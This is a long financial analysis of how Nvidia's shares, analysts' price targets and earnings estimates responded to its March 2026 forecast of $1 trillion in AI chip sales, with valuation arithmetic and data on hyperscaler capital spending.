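Investors were more willing to buy shares in some companies linked to Nvidia. Reuters' *Samsung shares rise after Nvidia's Huang flags tie-up on new AI chips* (2026) reported that Samsung rose as much as 5% in Seoul on March 17 after Huang thanked it for making Nvidia's new Groq chip. In morning trading Samsung was up 4.3%, the chipmaker SK Hynix 2.6% and South Korea's KOSPI index 2.7%, according to Business Recorder's *South Korea shares extend rally as chips rise on Nvidia optimism* (2026). Samsung beat the index by about 1.6 percentage points, but SK Hynix did not beat it. Investors seem to have rewarded Samsung for its work on the Groq chip rather than bidding up every chipmaker because of Huang's demand forecast.

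In New York on March 16, the memory and storage companies Sandisk, Western Digital and Micron gained 6.4%, 5.1% and 3.7%. Micron was about to report results, so its rise may have had little to do with the keynote. Amazon reached its intraday high after Huang said OpenAI would come to its cloud service, and closed up 2.0%.

These gains fit what investors had been telling Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen. According to Wallstreetcn, he wrote that many saw more upside in Nvidia's suppliers than in Nvidia. They wanted chip shares that could double, which for Nvidia would mean a market value of about $9 trillion.

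Share prices gave no clear sign that investors thought the forecast would hurt Nvidia's rivals. AMD, which also makes AI chips, rose 1.65%, the same as Nvidia, and Intel was almost unchanged.

### The rest of March

Stock Alarm's prices show a mostly downward path after the keynote:

| Date | Close | Change on the day | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | $183.22 | +1.6% | 217 million |
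| March 17 | $181.93 | –0.7% | 183 million |
| March 18 | $180.40 | –0.8% | 157 million |
| March 19 | $178.56 | –1.0% | 171 million |
| March 20 | $172.70 | –3.3% | 241 million |
| March 23 | $175.64 | +1.7% | 183 million |
| March 24 | $175.20 | –0.2% | 148 million |
| March 25 | $178.68 | +2.0% | 163 million |
| March 26 | $171.24 | –4.2% | 186 million |
| March 27 | $167.52 | –2.2% | 196 million |
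| March 30 | $165.17 | –1.4% | 186 million |
| March 31 | $174.40 | +5.6% | 226 million |

Nvidia's shares closed on March 18, two days after the keynote, back within 15 cents of their price on the Friday before it. On March 20 they fell below their average price over the previous 200 trading days, a level many traders watch, for the first time since May 2025, according to *NVDA Stock Rebounds But Remains Below Key Support For Second Session* (Paul, 2026). The S&P 500 closed that day at its lowest level of the year so far.

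News about the war drove much of the movement in both directions. *Stock Market Update* reported that on March 23 oil fell sharply and the S&P 500 gained 1.2% after President Trump called talks with Iran productive and paused strikes on its energy facilities. Reports of an American peace proposal helped stocks again on March 25.

Nvidia's shares mostly amplified the market's moves. They fell 9.9% from the close on March 16 to the close on March 30, their lowest of the month. The S&P 500 fell about 5.3% over the same days, to roughly 6,342 by StatMuse's figures. Nvidia's loss was a little less than twice the index's, about what its published betas imply, so the decline is weak evidence that investors were turning against the forecast. Other news about Nvidia had also come out by then, including a report that it was redesigning its Feynman chips because of limited manufacturing capacity, so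 later moves are harder to attribute to the keynote.

Nvidia's shares fell 1.6% over the whole of March. The S&P 500 fell more, by 5.1%, according to S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026). But Nvidia gained that lead before the keynote, partly by recovering from its fall after the February results. Between March 13 and the end of the month, it fell 3.2%, about twice as much as the index.

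Small investors became more positive about Nvidia's shares while the price was falling. Asianet Newsable reported that messages about Nvidia on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, rose 767% in the 24 hours around the keynote, and that the site's measure of sentiment moved from "bearish" to "neutral". Sentiment had reached "bullish" by March 22, when the shares were almost 6% below their close on the day of the keynote. It slipped back to "neutral" on March 23, although the shares rose that day.

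## What did analysts say, and what did they change?

Analysts were much more enthusiastic about the forecast than the share price suggested. Nearly all of them recommended Nvidia's shares before it and still did afterward. But few raised their price targets in March, and by mid-May they had raised their revenue estimates by only about 2% for fiscal 2027 and 5% for fiscal 2028. Most of the increases in price targets came in May, after the shares had climbed to record highs.

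### From revenue to a price target

A price target is the share price an analyst expects, usually twelve months ahead. To set one, the analyst forecasts revenue, subtracts costs and tax, and divides the remaining profit by the number of shares to get earnings per share. The last step is to judge how many dollars investors will pay for each dollar of those earnings, which is the forward earnings multiple:

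price target = expected earnings per share × multiple

Ruben Roy of Stifel set his $250 price target at 25 times his estimate of 2027 earnings, Roshan reported, so he must have expected earnings of about $10 per share. Nvidia was then trading at less than 22 times forward earnings.

Consensus estimates give a rough idea of how much extra revenue adds to a price target. In May analysts expected revenue of $491.2 billion and earnings of $11.26 per share in fiscal 2028, according to Newsquawk's *EARNINGS PRIMER*. With 24.3 billion shares, that is a profit of about $274 billion, or 56 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that margin, another $10 billion of revenue would add about 23 cents to earnings per share and, at 25 times earnings, nearly $6 to the target.

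If half of JPMorgan's two-year gap of $50 billion to $70 billion fell in 2027, that half would add $14 to $20 to a price target, or 5% to 8% of the bank's own $265. An analyst whose estimates matched the consensus could have raised a target by about that much because of Huang's forecast, but one who already expected more had no reason to.

Analysts who reiterate a target leave it unchanged. They may like the news but think their existing estimates already account for it. To raise a target, they have to change either the earnings estimate or the multiple, so a raise is better evidence that the news beat their expectations.

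### The notes after the keynote

Analysts praised Nvidia highly. Dan Ives of Wedbush called the $1 trillion forecast "a stunner" and a much-needed confidence boost for technology investors. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein wondered how anyone else could compete with Nvidia and thought the shares "almost absurdly valued", according to Sherwood News' *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants*. The table shows the main price targets after the keynote and the gain each implied from the March 16 close of $183.22. All of these analysts rated the shares "buy" or the equivalent, which some banks call "overweight" or "outperform".

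| Firm | Price target | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond James | $323, up from $291 | 76% |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $300 | 64% |
| Wedbush | $300 | 64% |
| Bernstein | $300 | 64% |
| Bank of America | $300 | 64% |
| Truist | $287, up from $283 | 57% |
| JPMorgan | $265 | 45% |
| Wells Fargo | $265 | 45% |
| Morgan Stanley | $260 | 42% |
| Goldman Sachs | $250 | 36% |
| Stifel | $250 | 36% |
| UBS | $245 | 34% |

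C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald made the boldest profit estimate, saying the forecast could mean earnings of around $15 per share in calendar 2027, 40% above a consensus of $10.69, the website PWS reported. At the profit margin in the May consensus, $15 per share would require about $650 billion of revenue, well above the roughly $510 billion that Huang's forecast leaves for 2027. Unless margins rose, Rubin Ultra, Groq racks and new orders would have to supply most of the difference.

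Muse's $300 target was 20 times his own $15 earnings estimate and 28 times the consensus. The higher multiple was high for Nvidia in March 2026 but not extraordinary by its past standards, so the target did not depend on his estimate.

Harlan Sur of JPMorgan was more interested in how long the boom would last. He argued that few rivals could copy Nvidia's range of seven chips, five rack systems and the software connecting them. He also expected growing demand for inference and a wider set of customers to sustain spending for longer than investors assumed. According to GMT8 Press' *Wall Street re-evaluates AI prospects*, he thought people had underestimated the part of the keynote about software libraries that use Nvidia's chips to speed up ordinary business computing. If he was right, Nvidia would have a source of demand that depended less on AI.

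Goldman Sachs' James Schneider wrote that Huang had met two expectations. Investors had wanted evidence that spending on AI would not peak in 2026, and the forecast covered sales through 2027. They had also wanted a stronger product for inference, and Nvidia presented the Groq rack. Wallstreetcn reported that Goldman expected the shares to keep a gain of about 2%, but they had lost it by Wednesday. The forecast matched Goldman's own estimates, so the bank had little reason to change its $250 target.

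Wells Fargo wrote that the forecast "beats the bogey", Asianet Newsable reported. A bogey is the number investors privately hope for, which is often higher than the published consensus. The bank still kept its price target at $265. On March 27 it called the forecast much too conservative, but it did not raise the target until May.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America looked at how many data centers customers would have to build for Nvidia to meet the forecast. He estimated that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $40 billion, of which Nvidia can compete for $20 billion to $30 billion. On those numbers, the $500 billion that Huang added would require about 17 to 25 gigawatts of new data centers.

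### Three raises and a cut

Simon Leopold of Raymond James raised his target by 11%, the largest increase among these notes. According to Parameter, he thought Rubin Ultra and the Groq racks could bring Nvidia's data-center revenue for the three years to about $1.3 trillion. That figure was more than a third above the consensus and relied heavily on products that Nvidia had not started to sell.

William Stein of Truist raised his estimate of 2027 data-center revenue from $439 billion to $468 billion and his earnings estimate from $10.12 to $11.48 per share. The extra $1.36 per share is about $33 billion of profit, more than the $29 billion of extra revenue, so he must also have changed other assumptions, perhaps about margins or the number of shares.

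Stein raised his earnings estimate by 13% but his price target by only $4. The old target was 28 times his old estimate and the new one was 25 times his new estimate, so he implicitly assumed that investors would pay less for each dollar of Nvidia's profit. At the old multiple, his new target would have been $321.

Morningstar raised its fair value estimate 8%, from $240 to $260, because the outlook for the next two years had improved. A fair value estimate is what Morningstar thinks the shares are worth over the long run, so it depends less on the next twelve months than a price target does. The increase would have been larger if the firm had not also lowered its estimates of Nvidia's long-term growth. Like Stein, Morningstar was more optimistic about Nvidia's sales through 2027 than about what those sales implied for later years.

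Morningstar was surprised that the shares barely moved and took this as a sign that investors doubted the forecast. Morningstar itself had few doubts, barring further wars or a financial crisis.

On March 31, the day after the shares' lowest close of the month, New Street Research cut its Nvidia price target from $307 to $275, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Price Target Lowered to $275.00 at New Street Research* (2026). The firm kept its buy rating, and the new target was still more than 50% above the share price.

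### Analysts with reservations

Patrick Moorhead saw the $1 trillion as a projection of demand rather than a firm revenue forecast, but he still considered it good news. He pointed out that hyperscalers were planning their data centers three to five years ahead around Nvidia's chips.

Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley made a similar point while recommending the shares. He wrote that investors should be skeptical of any chip company's view of demand two years ahead, but he saw reason to take Nvidia's more seriously. Land, power and space for data centers were scarce, so customers had to commit to projects that far in advance, and Nvidia could see their plans. His argument is plausible for projects that customers have already started, but weaker for those they have only planned.

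Other commentators thought the number was already expected. According to Dolphin Research's *NVDA GTC* (2026), analysts were already forecasting more than $1 trillion in data-center revenue over the three years and had hoped for firmer details about orders. Dolphin expected $1.15 trillion. The published averages were lower, at about $965 billion from Visible Alpha and $950 billion in Stein's note, so Dolphin was probably describing the more optimistic analysts.

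In *Nvidia Stock Prediction*, Kindig (2026) also argued that analysts' models already included most of the forecast. She attributed about $500 billion of it to 2027 and calculated that analysts' quarterly estimates for that year added up to $490.5 billion. Kindig had no obvious reason to play the forecast down, since she founded I/O Fund, which owned Nvidia shares, and was very bullish about the company in the long run.

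Dolphin and Wells Fargo therefore disagreed about what investors had been hoping for. Gene Munster, co-founder of the investment firm Deepwater Management, agreed with Wells Fargo and said demand was stronger than even the highest expectations. He thought investors were struggling to get comfortable with that. The share price jump faded, but this does not settle the disagreement because it could reflect either high hopes or doubts about the forecast.

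### The one sell rating

Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, the only analyst with a sell rating, saw little upside in the forecast. He thought Nvidia had become so large that it would struggle to keep growing at the same rate, Wallstreetcn reported. He estimated that Nvidia already had more than 80% of the AI chip market, and rivals such as Broadcom and AMD had recently made deals with hyperscalers.

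Goldberg had set out more of his case in December 2025, when his target was $140. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Faces Wall Street's Only Sell Rating* reported his concern about the $26 billion Nvidia had committed to spend on cloud computing. Nvidia said the money was for research and its own cloud services. Goldberg thought it worked more like a rebate, because Nvidia was promising to rent computing capacity that its customers could not fill. Such a promise makes it safer for customers to buy chips, so some chip demand would depend on Nvidia's own money.

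Goldberg also counted $6 billion that Nvidia had invested in private companies that year and $17 billion of further commitments. An unsigned arrangement with OpenAI could add another $100 billion. He called Nvidia's accounting opaque and thought its results did not fully reflect these obligations, but he did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

This argument matters to the forecast because a trillion dollars of sales is worth less to shareholders if Nvidia has to help customers pay for them. But the $26 billion is less than 3% of the trillion, and even everything on Goldberg's list adds up to only about $149 billion, two-thirds of it from a deal that no one had signed.

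His sell rating had been poorly timed so far. Nvidia's market value was approaching $4 trillion when Sherwood News' *There's only one Wall Street analyst with a sell rating on Nvidia* profiled him, and it was $4.45 trillion after the March keynote.

Two other analysts had hold ratings. One was probably Deutsche Bank, which had rated the shares a hold since at least January 2025. It repeated that on March 18, so the forecast did not change its rating.

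### How far estimates moved by mid-May

Changes in estimates are a better test of the forecast than price targets, which also reflect analysts' opinions about the multiple. But data providers average different groups of analysts, so estimates are comparable only when they come from the same provider. Kindig's article, for example, gives both $480 billion and $490.5 billion as the consensus for fiscal 2028, a gap about as large as many real revisions.

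Visible Alpha and Zacks, an investment research firm, each published estimates near the start and end of the period. The March figures for Zacks come from applying the growth rates in its *Bull of the Day* (2026), 63% and 27.5%, to Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue.

| Consensus estimate | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center revenue, fiscal 2027 (Visible Alpha) | $336.7 billion | $343.4 billion | +2.0% |
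| Total revenue, fiscal 2027 (Zacks) | about $352 billion | $360.3 billion | +2.4% |
| Total revenue, fiscal 2028 (Zacks) | about $449 billion | $472.9 billion | +5.4% |
| Earnings per share, 2027 (mixed providers) | $10.69 | $10.90 to $11.26 | +2% to +5% |

The earnings row is the least reliable because it compares the figure Muse quoted for calendar 2027 with fiscal 2028 estimates from Zacks and Newsquawk. Zacks' *Should You Buy NVIDIA After Impressive Q1 2027 Earnings and Guidance* gave its May figures a day after the May 20 results, but those estimates had changed by only 0.4% to 0.6% in the previous week. The March figures date from five days after the keynote, so they may already include some analysts' first reactions.

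Most of the change was in fiscal 2028, which makes sense because Huang's forecast newly covered calendar 2027. Across both years, analysts in the Zacks consensus raised their revenue estimates by about $33 billion. That is close to the $35 billion gap between the forecast and Visible Alpha's consensus, and roughly half of JPMorgan's gap. Analysts apparently took Huang's number seriously, but as a group they added little for the products he had left out.

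The quarterly results in February had a bigger effect than the March forecast on estimates for fiscal 2027. S&P Global reported that the results raised Visible Alpha's consensus for data-center revenue that year from $315.9 billion to $336.7 billion. This 6.6% rise took a few weeks and was three times the rise over the next two months.

Some analysts were slow to raise their estimates toward $1 trillion. Susquehanna expected $940 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue through 2027 until May 12, eight weeks after Huang had described $1 trillion as a minimum. It then raised its estimate to nearly $1 trillion, according to *Why analysts are raising Nvidia stock targets despite China and conflict concerns* (Roshan, 2026).

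### The May increases

Before the May results, many of the banks that had kept their targets in March raised them. The table combines the increases in Newsquawk's list with two from Motley Fool's *Nvidia Stock Investors Just Got Fantastic News from Wall Street* (2026). It also includes RBC, which did not change its target.

| Firm | Previous target | Target before the May results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
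| Cantor Fitzgerald | $300 | $350 | +17% |
| HSBC | $295 | $325 | +10% |
| Bank of America | $300 | $320 | +7% |
| Wells Fargo | $265 | $315 | +19% |
| KeyBanc | $275 | $300 | +9% |
| Morgan Stanley | $260 | $285 | +10% |
| UBS | $245 | $275 | +12% |
| TD Cowen | $235 | $275 | +17% |
| Susquehanna | $250 | $275 | +10% |
| RBC | $250 | $250 | 0% |

The $1 trillion forecast appeared in several of these notes, but analysts had known about it for two months. Over that time, hyperscalers had raised their capital spending plans, and analysts expected Nvidia to beat its guidance again. The shares had also risen, closing at a record $219.44 on May 11, 20% above their close on the day of the keynote. TD Cowen's old target of $235 was only 7% above that price, which left little expected gain to support a buy recommendation.

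These ten targets rose by 11% on average, while the consensus for 2027 earnings had risen by 2% to 5% since March. Some of the analysts had raised their own estimates by more than that, as Wells Fargo did with all of its estimates. But higher multiples probably explain a good part of the increase in targets. Investors had become willing to pay more for Nvidia's earnings, and analysts adjusted their targets to match.

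The new multiples were not extreme. Bank of America's $320 was 28 times its estimate of 2027 earnings, excluding Nvidia's cash, and Nvidia's forward multiple had ranged from 25 to 56 in the past, according to Miami Herald's *Keybanc raises Nvidia stock price target before earnings*. The target implies earnings of about $11.40 per share, almost the same as the consensus. The bank was recommending the shares on ordinary estimates, whereas Muse now expected $15 to $16 per share. (Motley Fool compared Muse's range with a consensus of $8.28, which appears to be for fiscal 2027. Against the consensus for fiscal 2028, he was 33% to 42% higher.)

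Morningstar, by contrast, left its fair value estimate at $260. Its rating fell from four stars out of five in March to three before the May results, as Morningstar's *Ahead of Earnings, Is Nvidia Stock a Buy, a Sell* shows, because the shares had moved closer to that estimate.

### How much weight does near-unanimity bear?

The day after the keynote, 54 of the 57 analysts tracked by the data provider Koyfin rated Nvidia a buy or better, two rated it a hold and one a sell. Their average price target was $267.54, 46% above the share price. Two days later, Parameter reported an average target of $274.16, with 40 buy ratings, one hold and no sells, so its group of analysts evidently did not include Goldberg.

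Analysts had rarely disagreed about Nvidia, so a nearly unanimous rating was not impressive. *Bull of the Day* appeared on a German finance site beside a list of past ratings, in which the most recent sell-type rating dates from April 2017. The list is incomplete, since it too omits Goldberg. Still, no bank on it had told clients to sell ahead of the 37% fall in the shares in early 2025. A rating that stays the same before both large rises and large falls does little to help investors predict either.

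Sherwood News observed that analysts tend to move as a herd, and that many recommend buying shares in the largest technology companies. One likely reason is that an analyst who is wrong along with everyone else loses less standing than one who is wrong alone. Banks also seek business from large companies, and analysts need access to executives. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, have the opposite incentive. Culper Research announced on May 13 that it was betting against Nvidia because of what it called the company's China problem, but the tally of ratings does not include firms like Culper.

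24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Q1 Earnings Tonight Could Send Shockwaves Across the Market* (2026) put the average price target at $272.94 on May 20, within 2% of Koyfin's March figure. Because the share price had risen, the implied gain had fallen from 46% to about 22%, but nearly all analysts still recommended buying.

The recommendations could still be right even if analysts were herding. Anyone who followed the sell ratings of 2017 would have missed most of Nvidia's rise. Analysts also consistently underestimated sales, despite their consistent optimism about the shares. Kindig notes that in early 2024 they expected revenue of $138.3 billion in fiscal 2028, less than a third of the March 2026 consensus for that year.

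## What growth did the share price already assume?

At $183.22, the closing price on March 16, Nvidia's shares cost about 17 times the profit that analysts expected for 2027, slightly less than the average for large American companies. A standard valuation formula suggests that investors needed Nvidia's profits to grow only about 4% a year after 2027 to earn a 10% return, though the growth needed depends heavily on the return they required. Either investors had already counted on most of the $1 trillion, or they doubted that the profits would arrive or last. The best evidence points to doubts about profits after 2027.

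### Seventeen times 2027 earnings

The consensus estimate of Nvidia's 2027 earnings was $10.69 per share, so the stock traded at 17.1 times expected earnings. C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald thought Nvidia could earn $15 per share, which would put the stock at 12.2 times earnings.

Sharecafe's *S&P 500 Earnings Show Strong Momentum* put the consensus estimate of the S&P 500's 2027 earnings at $364.54 in late February, and EconomicGreenfield's *S&P500 EPS Forecasts For 2025-2028 As Of April 10, 2026* (2026) put it at $377.94 on April 10. The index closed at 6,699.38 on March 16, which is 18.4 times the February estimate and 17.7 times the April one, and Nvidia traded at a lower multiple than either.

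The comparison comes out differently with earnings from other periods:

| Earnings used | Nvidia's multiple | S&P 500's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Past year | 37 | about 27 |
| Next 12 months | about 22 | about 21 |
| 2027 | 17 | about 18 |

The index's first two multiples come from FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), published four days before the keynote. Nvidia looks cheaper relative to the index on later years' earnings because analysts expected its profits to grow much faster. AlphaStreet's *Nvidia (NVDA) Projects $1 Trillion in AI Chip Sales Through 2027* (2026) argued that investors were already paying a premium multiple for Nvidia's lead in AI. Nvidia's multiple was higher than the index's on past earnings, but not on the earnings expected for 2027.

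*NVIDIA Trades Below the S&P 500’s Forward P/E* (Asuncion, 2026) reported that by March 27, when Nvidia's shares had fallen to $167.52, even their multiple of the next 12 months' earnings was below the index's, for the first time in 13 years. Nvidia's multiple was low partly because multiples were falling across the market. The S&P 500's fell from 22.0 at the end of 2025 to 20.3 on March 19, according to *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026), because analysts raised their profit estimates while share prices fell.

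A low multiple can mean that shares are a bargain or that investors expect profits to fall. The memory-chip maker Micron is an extreme case. On March 20 its shares cost less than five times its expected earnings for fiscal 2027, according to *S&P 500 Earnings Update* (2026). Analysts expected earnings to drop 14% the following year.

### Working backward from the price

A share is worth the cash its owner will eventually receive, with later payments counting for less. If a company pays out all its profit, and that profit grows at the same rate forever, the sum of all the payments simplifies to:

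price = profit / (required return − growth)

Profit here means next year's profit per share, and the required return is the yearly return investors demand for holding the shares. Since the price is known, the formula can be turned around to find the growth that would justify it:

growth = required return − (profit / price)

Profit of $10.69 is 5.8% of $183.22. With a required return of 10%, the growth rate is therefore about 4.2%. On Muse's $15, it is only 1.8%. Each point added to the required return adds a point to growth:

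| Required return | Growth implied on $10.69 | Growth implied on $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.2% | –0.2% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 12% | 6.2% | 3.8% |

These are low rates for a company whose revenue had just risen 65% in a year. At 10%, the same formula gives implied growth of about 4.5% for the S&P 500, nearly the same as Nvidia's. The index's earnings per share have grown faster than that, by 8.8% a year since 1993 according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *ROARING 2020s*, but this is a less fair comparison. The formula assumes companies pay out all their profit, whereas those in the index kept part of it to invest or to buy back shares, both of which raise later earnings per share.

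That comparison assumes that Nvidia is no riskier than the average company, which is hard to defend. Its shares tend to move about 2.2 times as much as the market, and investors usually want a higher return for that risk. If safe bonds return 4% and the market returns 8%, the usual rule adds 2.2 times the difference to the bond return, which makes Nvidia's required return 12.8%. The implied growth is then 7.0% for Nvidia and 2.5% for the index. So the price implied low growth only if investors would accept a return close to the market's.

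The formula simplifies in other ways:

- Nvidia does not have all its profit available to pay out. Its free cash flow in fiscal 2026, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $96.6 billion, or 80% of its $120.1 billion profit. If it could pay out 80% every year, the implied growth at a 10% return would be 5.3%.
- The calculation treats 2027's profit as arriving a year after the purchase, and it ignores 2026's profit altogether. These two errors nearly cancel out, and correcting both raises the growth rate only to about 4.4%.
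- No company's profit grows at a constant rate. This matters most, because very different futures justify the same price.

For example, each of these paths for profit after 2027 gives a price of $183 at a 10% return:

| 2028 and 2029 | Growth after that |
|---|---|
| Up 4.2% each year | 4.2% |
| Down by a third in 2028, then up 6.3% in 2029 | 6.3% |
| Up 20% each year | 2.2% |

An investor who expected a slump in 2028 and one who expected two more years of boom could therefore have agreed on the price.

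### The years after 2027

Huang's forecast ended in 2027, but about nine-tenths of the share price depended on profits after that. Analysts expected earnings of about $8.28 per share for fiscal 2027 and $10.69 for the year after, a total of about $19, or about a tenth of the $183.22 share price.

If Muse was right about 2027 and nothing else changed, the extra $4.31 of profit per share would be worth about 2% of the share price. The shares would be worth 40% more if profits in every later year were also 40% higher than investors had assumed. Nearly all of the forecast's value to shareholders therefore came from what it suggested about later years, which it did not cover.

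JPMorgan estimated that the forecast implied $50 billion to $70 billion more revenue than expected. At Nvidia's expected profit margin, that would bring in $28 billion to $39 billion of profit, less than 1% of the company's market value. Price targets rise by much more than this because analysts multiply the extra earnings by about 25, which assumes that they recur. The brief jump after Huang gave the number added $131 billion to the market value, so buyers were evidently assuming that too. Anyone who thought the extra sales would happen only once had good reason to sell to those buyers.

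Strong sales in 2027 do not guarantee strong sales in 2028, because Nvidia mostly sells equipment rather than subscriptions. If customers build as many data centers in 2028 as in 2027, at the same cost, Nvidia's sales stay flat. Sales grow only if customers build more data centers each year, spend more on each one, or replace old chips sooner. Customers who have rushed to build by 2027 might need less equipment afterward.

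Nvidia was much more optimistic. In October 2025 it predicted that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2030, which Morningstar calculated as growth of 40% a year from 2025. If Nvidia's profits grew that fast from 2028 through 2030, a share price of $183.22 would imply a 10% annual return only if profits then shrank by about 5% a year forever. Either investors were not pricing the shares on that prediction, or they expected Nvidia to receive much less of the money.

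### Growth at $5 trillion

Goldberg doubted that such a large company could keep growing at the same rate. Investors call this the "law of large numbers", though the term means something else in statistics.

When Nvidia's yearly revenue was $10 billion, growing by 50% took $5 billion of new sales, but at $500 billion it would take $250 billion, more than the company's entire revenue in fiscal 2026. Based on Bank of America's estimate of Nvidia's potential sales per gigawatt of data centers, customers would have to build about 8 to 12 gigawatts more than they built the year before.

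The same problem applies to market value. At $5 trillion, a 10% annual return means $500 billion a year in cash payments and share gains. Nvidia's value rose fivefold between June 2023 and October 2025, and another fivefold rise would take it to $25 trillion. Even doubling from its March level would take it to about $9 trillion, roughly the combined economic output of Germany and India, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion," why is NVIDIA still struggling* (2026).

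Nvidia's size is a good reason not to expect the next few years to resemble the last few. It is a weaker explanation for the response on March 16, since the company was just as large the day before. The investors TD Cowen had heard from wanted shares that could double, which is much more than a 10% return requires any time soon. Their preference could hold down Nvidia's price even if they believed the whole forecast.

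### Already in the price, or not believed?

The main argument that investors had already counted on the $1 trillion is that the figure was close to the consensus. Before Huang spoke, sales for 2026 alone were on track to exceed $320 billion, according to Futuriom.

But this explanation makes the low multiple harder to understand. If investors had counted on the full trillion, they expected about $510 billion of data-center revenue in 2027. Adding Nvidia's smaller businesses and applying the same profit margin gives earnings of about $12.26 per share. On that basis, the shares cost only 15 times 2027 earnings, and the growth implied at a 10% return falls from 4.2% to 3.3%. At the same share price, counting on more of the trillion therefore implies lower expectations for the years after it.

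Morningstar took the flat response as disbelief, and Gene Munster held a similar view. Morningstar trusted the forecast because it thought AI companies were still short of computing power and few if any of the leading cloud companies would cut their AI spending in the next two years. DePorre also wrote that AI shares had done badly for months and that investors still had no confidence that the shares were good value.

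A flat share price is also what one would expect if the price already reflected the news, which weakens this argument. Morningstar raised its forecasts for the next two years but lowered its forecast for long-term growth, which suggests another possible explanation. An investor who made the same changes, but cut long-term growth a little more, could have accepted the full $1 trillion forecast and still seen no reason to pay more for the shares.

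Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought investors were worried about what came later. He wrote that the shares were "discounting a falloff in earnings not yet in evidence", according to Sherwood News. A share price of $183.22 would imply a drop in profit of about 27% in 2028, assuming Muse's estimate of $15 a share for 2027, long-run growth of 4.2% after the drop, and a 10% return for investors.

### Evidence that would settle it

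The most direct evidence would be forecasts from investors, rather than analysts, for 2027 and for a later year such as 2029. The next best evidence is how the shares respond to later news. If investors doubted the $1 trillion forecast, the shares should rise as customers turn their plans into signed orders and Nvidia reports the sales. If they had already counted on it, the same news should have little effect. If they feared a slump after 2027, orders for 2028 and beyond should affect the shares more than another strong quarter.

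By mid-May the share price had risen much more than the consensus estimate of 2027 earnings, which suggests that investors were becoming less sceptical. But the S&P 500 had gained 5% by mid-April, so part of the rise probably came from greater optimism about the market as a whole.

By July, Nvidia was trading at 18 times its expected earnings for the next 12 months, its lowest multiple since early 2019, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Analysts had raised their profit estimate for fiscal 2027 by 13% in three months, but the shares were only about 7% above their March 16 close. If investors had mainly doubted sales through 2027, the shares should have kept pace with those estimates.

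The PHLX Semiconductor Index was up 74% for the year and Micron 229%, so investors had not lost faith in AI spending as a whole. Bloomberg's explanation was that they were selling Nvidia to buy other chip companies, and it pointed to competition from rivals and from customers' own chips. This suggests that investors were worried more about how long Nvidia's profits would last than about demand in general, although some may just have been taking profits on a share they already owned a lot of.

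By November 23 the gap was much wider. Jadeja (2026) reported in *This Is the Number That Could Change Nvidia Stock's Outlook for 2027* that the shares were at $152.55, about 10 times expected earnings for fiscal 2028. The estimate of those earnings had risen from $12.82 to $15.85 per share in 90 days, which put the consensus above the figure that had made Muse an outlier in March. At a 10% return, the formula implies that profits would shrink by 0.4% a year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Fiscal 2028 Earnings Multiple Drops to About 9.2 Times* (2026) compared the December multiple with a five-year average of about 35, but that average probably uses nearer-term earnings, which would exaggerate the drop.

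By November, Huang had resigned and the United States had announced new export controls, so that month's share price is a poor guide to what investors believed in March. The July price predates both events and is better evidence that investors doubted growth in later years more than the $1 trillion forecast.

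## Why did investors doubt that customers could keep spending?

Nvidia's customers were spending far more on AI data centers than AI was bringing in, and some could pay only with outside funding. Investors therefore feared that spending would peak, perhaps as early as 2026. Spending did not peak that year, and the largest customers plan to spend more in 2027. But their spending now uses up most of the cash their businesses produce, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the fall, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations.

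### Who buys the chips

Huang said in March that the top five hyperscalers accounted for 60% of Nvidia's business. The share was similar in the quarter that ended in October 2026, when hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-center equipment, 56% of the total, according to Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. The rest went to governments, other businesses and neoclouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that build data centers and rent out computing power.

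| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers | Everyone else | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $35 billion | about $16 billion | 69% |
| July 2026 | $49 billion | $40 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

(The 2025 row is worked out from the growth rates that Tunguz gives.)

Nvidia presents this broader mix as an answer to talk of a bubble. Finance chief Colette Kress told investors in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data-center business, a statement Fortune (2026) called a data-driven rebuttal. Constellation Research reported that Huang had gone further in March, when he expected the 40% to eventually become the larger part because factories and other industrial sites need computing on the premises.

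The two groups overlap more than the table suggests. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that hyperscalers were among the companies renting from neoclouds, to add to what they were building themselves. Some of the "everyone else" revenue therefore depends on hyperscalers' budgets. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from both groups. Having more buyers protects Nvidia if one of them cuts back, but much less if the labs renting from them run short of money.

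### Capital spending against cash

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. Adding a fifth company, such as Oracle, brings the total close to the $700 billion that investors had in mind at the time of Huang's keynote. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how the four companies' plans changed:

| Company | Plan in October | Plan in January | Increase (from the middle of each range) |
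|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | at least $140 billion (estimate) | up to 21% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $175–185 billion | 11% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $115–135 billion | 12% |
| Total | $720–740 billion | at least $640 billion | up to 14% |

Nvidia uses a higher figure, nearly $800 billion for the top five in 2026. A July estimate from FactSet was about the same and included customer prepayments and finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). A finance lease is a long rental that works much like buying with borrowed money. The wider definition and the fifth company probably explain most of the difference.

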